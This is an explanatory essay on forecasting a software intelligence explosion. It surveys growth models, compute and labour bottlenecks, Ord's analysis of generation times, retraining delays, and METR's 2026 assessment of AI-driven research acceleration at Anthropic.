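Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates the whole course of such an explosion. The scenario starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons. The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities.

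| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers duplicate work and still share the same computers. In Davidson and Houlden's basic equation, λ, which accounts for duplicated work, is 0.6, and labour and compute each contribute half of research effort. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast. Making each researcher think 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, a larger effect because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8, partly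 because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

They reached their median r of 1.2 by adjusting the estimate for computer vision several times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Later stages of training and better tools add further gains | 4 |
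| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy gains at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is partly a guess, and some are large enough to reverse the conclusion. Without the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, the other adjustments would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

Davidson and Houlden then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of overall AI progress, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, happened within one year. In 18% of runs, at least ten years of progress happened within one year. At least three years of progress happened within four months in 41% of runs, and at least ten years in 12%.

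The 57% figure depends little on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden keep Davidson's earlier guess that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. With compute fixed, three years' worth of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, which takes one year if software improves six times as fast as before. They gave equal chances to initial speed-ups of 2–4, 4–8, 8–16 and 16–32 times, so about 60% of runs start at least that fast and would reach three years' worth of progress within a year even if the pace never changed. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Making the same progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast as before. Only about 21% of runs start at that speed, but 41% make that much progress in four months.

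Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still expect three years of progress in one year, as long as full automation initially makes research several times faster. A forecast that the whole change will happen within months depends much more on r.

The simulated explosion ends because Davidson and Houlden put a ceiling on how good software can become with a fixed amount of compute. No algorithm could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert, so some limit must exist. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. From the median start of 1.2, r falls below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings. Progress then slows, although software keeps improving for a long time.

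The estimate of the ceiling comes from comparing AI training with human learning. It assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research would need about 10^28 operations of training, while a human brain uses about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That difference alone leaves room for software to become roughly 10,000 times more efficient. The estimate then allows for a further gain of between 10,000-fold and 10-billion-fold, because people have little data to learn from, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects, and have brains that evolution could change only in limited ways.

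These allowances involve a lot of guesswork, and Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling an especially large uncertainty. That distance matters most for the extreme outcomes. In 40% of their runs, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so software alone can't produce ten years of progress in one year, however high r is at the start.

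## Can a shortage of compute, data or human work stop the acceleration?

The simplest form of the growth equation includes researchers' labour but leaves out the computers they need to run experiments and the data they need to train models. If AI multiplies a company's research labour by a thousand, but its computers can run only as many experiments as before, progress may speed up by far less than a thousand times. Step 4 of the argument holds only if the extra labour can make up for the inputs that don't grow with it.

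### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists describe this problem with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γ · K^s + (1 − γ) · L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, which replaces E in the growth equation. K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of compute can get by with more research labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like lorries and drivers, and hiring more drivers without buying lorries achieves little. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

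Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays fixed, and labour rises. The table shows how many times research effort increases.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 |

In the first row, s is −1, so F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). As L grows, 0.5/L approaches zero and F rises towards 2, but F stays below 2 however many researchers the company adds.

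Whenever σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, but the ceiling may be high. With equal weights and a σ of 0.9, it is 512 times the original effort. With a σ of 0.5 and a weight on compute of only 10%, it is 10 times. So even if labour and compute are complements, progress may not stall early. But if λ is below 1, the pace of progress rises by less than research effort does. With a λ of 0.6, the 32-fold rise in the middle row makes progress about 8 times as fast.

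Davidson and Houlden's basic equation uses the middle case, with σ at 1 and equal weights, so their simulated explosions already allow for some shortage of compute, though not for a hard limit.

### What fixed compute does to r

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when fully automated research would keep accelerating with fixed compute. The answer depends on σ.

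| σ | Condition for continued acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very demanding, because if ideas got easier to find with every advance, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

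Ho and Whitfill applied the middle condition to their own estimates of r. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, γ equals compute's share of the spending, which they put at about two-thirds. Holding compute fixed then cuts r to a third of its value. Their central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and their estimate based on OpenAI's staff and compute falls from 0.96 to 0.32. The top of their 90% interval for language models falls from 3.21 to just above 1.

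Davidson and Houlden also adjusted r for compute that stops growing, but they cut it by a quarter, from 4 to 3, instead of by two-thirds. If they had made the larger cut at that point in their calculation and kept their later adjustments the same, their final r would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

The two-thirds figure has weaknesses too. It assumes that σ is exactly 1, and it is based on what companies spent when people did the research. Ho and Whitfill's own range for compute's share is 0.59 to 0.75. For progress to accelerate, r must exceed about 2.4 at the bottom of that range and 4 at the top.

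### Opposite answers from the same companies

Nobody has measured σ for AI research directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how AI companies spent their money. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to the wages of AI researchers. Companies should have responded by shifting heavily towards compute if it can easily replace people, or by continuing to hire people to work alongside their computers if it can't. In the model, compute per employee rises by σ% when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

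Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first analysis estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, compute per employee tends to be about six times higher when the price of compute relative to wages is half as high. Labour and compute would then be close substitutes, and fixed compute would not prevent an explosion.

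The second analysis counts experiments instead of raw compute. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, so a test may be useful only if it is close in size to the company's largest training run. Those runs have grown enormously. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, the same budget buys twice as much compute but only a fifth as many full-sized experiments.

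Measured this way, full-sized experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they couldn't do without it, whereas buying more compute as it got cheaper would suggest that it is a good substitute for researchers. The second analysis therefore estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

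Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second analysis, where it implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. They also estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

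The first estimate is also unstable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, the estimate dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. If the first analysis described AI research correctly, the second, which takes the size of training runs into account, should have given the same answer, but its answer was completely different. This is a reason to take the second analysis seriously despite its poorer data.

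### Getting more from the same compute

The value of σ therefore depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. People who expect an explosion have several reasons to think researchers could avoid this growth.

Researchers might ease a shortage of compute by learning from small runs. If they can predict what will happen at full size from a run a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand small experiments with the compute for one full-sized one. But Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't change the condition for an explosion if the fraction stays at a thousandth. For compute to keep becoming less of a constraint, AI has to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that a ten-thousandth is enough, and then a hundred-thousandth. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly find better ways to extrapolate, but they call the evidence on compute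 mixed.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. But the company can also use the method to improve its largest model, and the next idea then has to work in that model. If an experiment must use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, it needs as much compute as before. The savings help most when researchers can learn what they need from models well behind the best.

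AI could also choose experiments more carefully. Suppose 5 of every 100 experiments lead to an improvement. An AI that could always predict which ones would succeed would get 20 times as many improvements from the same computers. This gain could not be repeated, because every experiment it ran would already succeed. To gain more, the AI would need ideas that bring larger improvements.

These replies make a large burst of progress more believable than a self-sustaining acceleration. Within a few months of automating its research, a company might run smaller experiments, choose them better and lose fewer to coding errors. If that made software progress 20 times as fast for a while, governments would face much the same emergency whether or not σ later turned out to be below 1.

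Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers should run experiments on the research process, because better statistics on past spending won't settle the matter. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. If the groups with little compute did almost as well, compute would matter less than the second analysis suggests. Researchers could also take algorithms that work in small training runs and test how many still help in large ones. A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data, which past studies could not control for. However, only a few companies have enough compute to test methods at the largest scale.

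Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Problems whose solutions a computer can check avoid both limits, because models can learn from their own attempts. Much of AI research offers such problems, but in biology feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. A data shortage may therefore be a smaller obstacle to AI improving at AI research than to it becoming equally good at everything else.

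### The tasks that AI can't do

Most estimates of r assume full automation. If people still have to do a few essential tasks, those tasks can limit the speed of the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours. Even if AI does 90 of those hours of work instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so it goes only ten times as fast.

In *Past automation and future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They study the whole economy, using past automation as a guide, and argue that weak links "tame the growth explosion". When machines become very productive at some tasks, those tasks become cheap, and total output comes to depend on the tasks that machines still can't do. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

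The formula for the limit also shows how it can move. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and AI labour on all the other tasks is unlimited, the greatest possible speed-up is

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and it has to be below 1 for the limit to exist.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Greatest speed-up at σ = 0 | Greatest speed-up at σ = 0.5 |
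|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In the first column, every task is equally indispensable, and the gain comes from moving people to the tasks that AI can't do. In the second, abundant automated work can partly make up for scarce human work. In both, the limit rises as the human-only share falls. The acceleration stops if a weak link is permanent, but it may continue if AI removes each weak link quickly enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast the human-only share will shrink.

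Past automation suggests that the need for human work will shrink gradually. Machines took over farming and manufacturing tasks over many decades, and new bottlenecks appeared as old ones went away. AI research may be different, because it is mostly digital and AI companies know their own work unusually well.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek treat the speed of automation as the crucial variable in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). In their model, AI is one sector in a network of sectors whose advances help one another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The result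 requires the share of tasks that only humans can do to keep falling quickly, though not to reach zero. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will hold research back.

### Separating efficiency from capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tried to estimate whether automation is fast enough. The usual growth equation treats a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary ones, which he wanted to avoid.

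His model instead has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve quickly, because neither can replace the other.

If AI only becomes more efficient, it does its own tasks ever faster, but research is still limited by the tasks that people have to do. If AI instead learns to do more and more tasks but never needs less compute for each one, a company with a fixed amount of compute has to spread it over more tasks. Its total research labour can never exceed its human staff plus the fixed number of artificial researchers that its computers can run. Research labour would therefore rise once, by a large amount, and then stay level while ideas kept getting harder to find.

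For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculated a rate of return that has to exceed 1. The efficiency return resembles the r of earlier estimates, but mainly concerns the cost of running AI rather than training it. He estimated that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

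Capability was harder to estimate because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He then used the distribution of work across task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

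His central assumption is that the human-only share shrinks by a constant proportion with every doubling and never quite reaches zero. He attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to growing compute, which wouldn't be available in an explosion driven by software alone. His figures imply that software progress shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year. His capability condition requires only about 28% a year, so the capability return is 3.45.

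According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, and at that rate it would halve in a year. That is slower than Tadepalli's central estimate but faster than his condition requires. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's compute was also growing, and some of the change may have come from staff learning to delegate work that AI could already do.

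Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of them, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Explosions happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

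The estimate of capability may be too favourable because it assumes that longer tasks are always harder, so an AI that can handle tasks of a certain length can do every kind of research task up to that length. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, which suggests that the kind of work also matters. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. If models are weak at learning on the job, longer time horizons might hide this for some time.

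The model also leaves out two things that matter for a fast takeoff. The first is compute for experiments. The model includes only the compute that runs artificial researchers, so they never wait for a test to finish. If experiments are a bottleneck, fewer than 49% of the simulations would end in an explosion. The second is an AI that does all the research, or that chooses research directions far better than any person. Including such an AI would raise the share, but the model treats better judgement only as doing the same task more efficiently. The 49% figure therefore offers little guidance to someone who expects full automation within a few years.

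### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

All these models project what would happen if AI took over more of the work. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) instead asks how strong the loop is now. He concluded in September that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect runaway improvement.

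Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's case in four claims: AI can automate only short pieces of research; returns diminish, so each gain in AI's ability speeds up research less than the one before; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money; and AI progress shows no sign of speeding up.

Naam also doubts that companies can make up for these problems by adding more agents. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues against expecting dramatic gains from large groups of agents working in parallel. Lambert likewise expects repeated work and other losses to increase as companies add agents. Both arguments imply that λ is low, as Davidson and Houlden also assume.

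Naam's third claim, that each unit of AI progress costs more research spending than the last, has independent support. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found the same thing. But they also found that progress had accelerated, which contradicts Naam's fourth claim. Cotra and Denain's later finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026 contradicts it too. This evidence doesn't refute the third claim, because progress can speed up while its price rises if spending rises faster still.

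Naam's estimate that the loop falls short of the threshold by a factor of five to ten depends on how much AI has helped researchers so far. His measure draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported falls short by a factor of less than two. On the same scale, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is possible, since the engineers may well have overestimated their gain, but much of Naam's gap depends on discounting their report.

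The best answer to Naam is that the loop is too weak today but may get stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the level an explosion would need, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The weak-link argument itself also gives them a reason to expect the loop to strengthen. If σ is 0 and AI labour is plentiful, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h. Raising the automated share of work from 1% to 26%, the increase Anthropic reported, lifts that limit by about a third, while the same 25-point rise from 74% to 99% lifts it 26-fold. The loop could therefore become powerful within a few generations of AI, even if it looks weak while people still do most of the work.

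This answer is weaker if AI finds the last few tasks much harder than the earlier ones, because the share might then stay at 74% for years. It also assumes that people are the scarcest input. Once AI does 99% of the work, the 26-fold gain appears only if the company's computers can run the experiments that the extra researchers want. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate of σ is about right, the computers can't run them all, and Naam could be right even after AI has taken over nearly all the human work.

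## How quickly can one round of improvement follow another?

Even a company with all the compute, data and research labour it could use would need time to build each new AI system. The usual growth equation leaves out this time because it treats improvement as continuous, so that slightly better software speeds up research at once. In practice, AI improves in rounds. One system helps to develop a successor, which developers must train and test before it can work on the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from fields such as epidemiology, where it means the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

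### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Solomonoff's 1985 version of the Moore's law argument shows how shorter and shorter rounds could produce an explosion. AI does the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and computing speed becomes infinite at year 4.

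Each round in this model brings the same gain, one doubling, so the explosion comes entirely from the rounds getting shorter. But they would have to become implausibly short. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. In each round, the AI would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double every round to become infinite in a finite time. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, and speed never becomes infinite.

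### Rounds of fixed length

Now suppose that every round takes six months and can't be shortened, but the gains grow with each round. Capability starts at 1, and the first four rounds multiply it by 2, 4, 16 and 256.

| Round | Time at the end | Capability at the end | Average doubling time during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 | 3 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 128 | 1.5 months |
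| 4 | 24 months | 32,768 | About 3 weeks |

A fifth round would multiply capability by 65,536, to more than two billion. But the curve has no vertical asymptote, which would be a date before which capability passes every finite level, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord points out that no rule for the gains, however steep, would produce an asymptote here.

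In the table, each level of capability is twice the square of the one before. Bostrom's equation also makes growth depend on the square of intelligence, but because it is continuous, intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time.

Seeing doubling times fall towards zero isn't enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. They halve from one round to the next both in the table and in Solomonoff's model. But Solomonoff's model has one doubling at each speed, while the rounds in the table contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so each of those rounds still takes six months.

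### Ord's theorem

The theorem covers rounds of any length. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

where Σ means the sum over all rounds. In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

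Capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to an infinite total. If the rounds shrink too slowly to fit into a finite time, only finitely many happen before any date, however large the gain from each. If the gains have a finite total, capability can't rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many rounds.

Whether growth has a vertical asymptote has little to do with how dangerous it would be. Suppose the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability. The rounds take about 101 years in total and their gains add up to infinity, so capability has a vertical asymptote. But if capability starts at 1, it reaches only about 70 after 50 years. The process with six-month rounds has no asymptote, and it passes 32,000 in two years.

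### Dangerous growth without an asymptote

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become literally infinite. A fast takeoff depends on how far capability rises before some limit slows it down, and a few large rounds of improvement could be enough to produce one.

Improving software in rounds can be much slower than improving it continuously. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues used, which make r about 1.4, continuous improvement makes software 500 times better after 17 months and infinitely good after about 19. If each improvement instead starts helping with research only at the end of a three-month round, software is about 18 times better after 18 months and takes about 30 months to become 500 times better. Growth is still accelerating at that point, and the next three-month round improves software almost ninefold.

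Ord thinks the generation time will probably reach a minimum. Growth would then speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a steady percentage rate once they reached that minimum, and level off as AI approached a ceiling. The steady phase could still be extremely fast. If each round doubles capability, cutting the generation time from six months to one month raises yearly growth from 4-fold to 4,096-fold.

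Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that pace, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that he thought recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. But he found an explosion credible, and he considered the possible speed-ups one of the biggest issues in AI even if no explosion happened.

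Rising growth rates in early measurements don't prove that AI capability is heading for a vertical asymptote, where it would go to infinity at a finite time. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability rises about 310-fold in a year, but it remains finite at every later date. An estimate of r above 1 over a few years isn't proof either, because the theorem's conditions depend on all future rounds. Ord treats such an estimate as limited evidence for an explosion, and he recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

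An asymptote in one measure may also mean very little. If an AI fails on one task in a thousand, it completes about a thousand tasks between failures. If it stops failing, that number becomes infinite, but the AI's reliability on that kind of task has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. METR's time horizon is similar, so an infinite time horizon wouldn't mean infinite intelligence.

### What sets the length of a round today

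The generation time depends on which part of an AI system developers are trying to improve. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for a better scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. He expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out quickly. An agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but if the underlying model stayed the same, the agent would soon use up most of the useful changes.

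Training is the most important delay in software progress. According to Chan and colleagues, a leading model's training run can take three months or more. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

The trend toward longer training runs probably can't continue for long, because a very long run wastes money. A developer that starts early gets more computing time but has to use older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve by a factor of g each year, the most efficient length for a run is 12/ln(g) months. Epoch AI's central estimates were that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 4.05 and the most efficient length is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected training runs to reach that length around 2027.

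The same formula suggests that training runs would become much shorter during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a run would fall to about one month. Eth and Davidson similarly argue in a 2025 Forethought report that when progress is very fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date before it is finished, so developers have a strong reason to use shorter runs.

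Developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by training it further on particular skills, writing better prompts or building a better scaffold. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. Developers can also make the finished model cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, so that a company could run more artificial researchers almost immediately.

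Little of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from pretraining, which suggests that developers can improve a model a lot without pretraining a new one. But the later stages of training take time too, and they have been getting longer. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much developers can gain by repeatedly improving the same model.

### How much retraining slows an explosion

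If companies do have to train new models from scratch, Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and new algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. The developer could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If every round brought the same 30-fold gain, the runs would last about 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, and so on, and even an infinite number of them would take only three months in total.

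This would satisfy the Zeno condition only if training times could keep shrinking forever, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum. Before then, though, the example allows four generations of models in about 90 days, each trained with methods 30 times as efficient as the last. So whether gains that large are available matters much more than whether training times could approach zero.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The simpler estimate starts from a rough guess that software has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the training time, which uses up the gain from one more doubling. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.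 The delay matters more if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. For example, if one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it.

Davidson also built spreadsheet models that start when AI has just taken over all of AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how long software in these models then takes to become infinitely good.

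| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time when the first run takes 100 days, far more than the 20% in the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up before full automation, while the last column assumes runs still take 100 days when progress is already ten times as fast. Retraining therefore causes the longest delay if full automation arrives suddenly.

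Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs became shorter first, or developers found large improvements that didn't require retraining. In the middle row, retraining lengthens the explosion from five months to well over a year, which is no longer a fast takeoff.

These figures are rough. The spreadsheets treat retraining as continuous and set no minimum length for a round, so their infinite endpoints are unrealistic for the reasons Ord gives. Davidson's simpler estimate also assumes developers can split training among enough chips running in parallel. He warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

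### Steps that have to follow one another

Research has a similar limit, because some of it can't start until earlier work is finished. Suppose a project needs ten three-day experiments, and researchers have to see the result of each one before choosing the next. The project takes 30 days, whether the company has ten researchers or a million.

With enough compute, the company could simultaneously run every experiment it might need. If each experiment has two possible results, the company must run 1,023 experiments, and the project takes three days. If each has ten possible results, it must run more than a billion. Using more computers to save time can therefore become unaffordable, even when AI researchers are plentiful.

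In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models miss this limit. They allow for duplicated work, but assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. With enough researchers, progress could be arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

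He proposes adding "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the ability to use it in parallel. In the growth equation, λ falls to zero once a company has more researchers than it can use, so adding more achieves nothing until its tools improve.

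Suppose that r is above 1, so the usual models predict an explosion after full automation. What happens then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with research labour, the explosion happens as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research labour but faster than AI software, the explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

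AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips can't remove that delay, although faster chips can shorten it.

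The limit applies to adding researchers, but AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent. A better researcher might find in three experiments what others would find in ten, which would shorten the 30-day project to nine days without more parallel work. Trammell therefore doesn't claim that parallelization limits will prevent or even delay an explosion.

Researchers have barely studied how large these limits are. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up nanoGPT training, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some point, extra agents would mostly duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how quickly that point moves.

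## How fast is AI research accelerating now?

Estimating how strong the feedback loop is today with any of the growth models requires measurements from inside AI companies, and the companies published very few before 2026. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their own figures, and Anthropic let outside researchers examine much more than it published.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

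Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's AI was speeding up its own development. They reported their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

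METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data and put the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change.

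The interval allows for noise in the data but not for every choice METR made in analysing them. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 could be an artefact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

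METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

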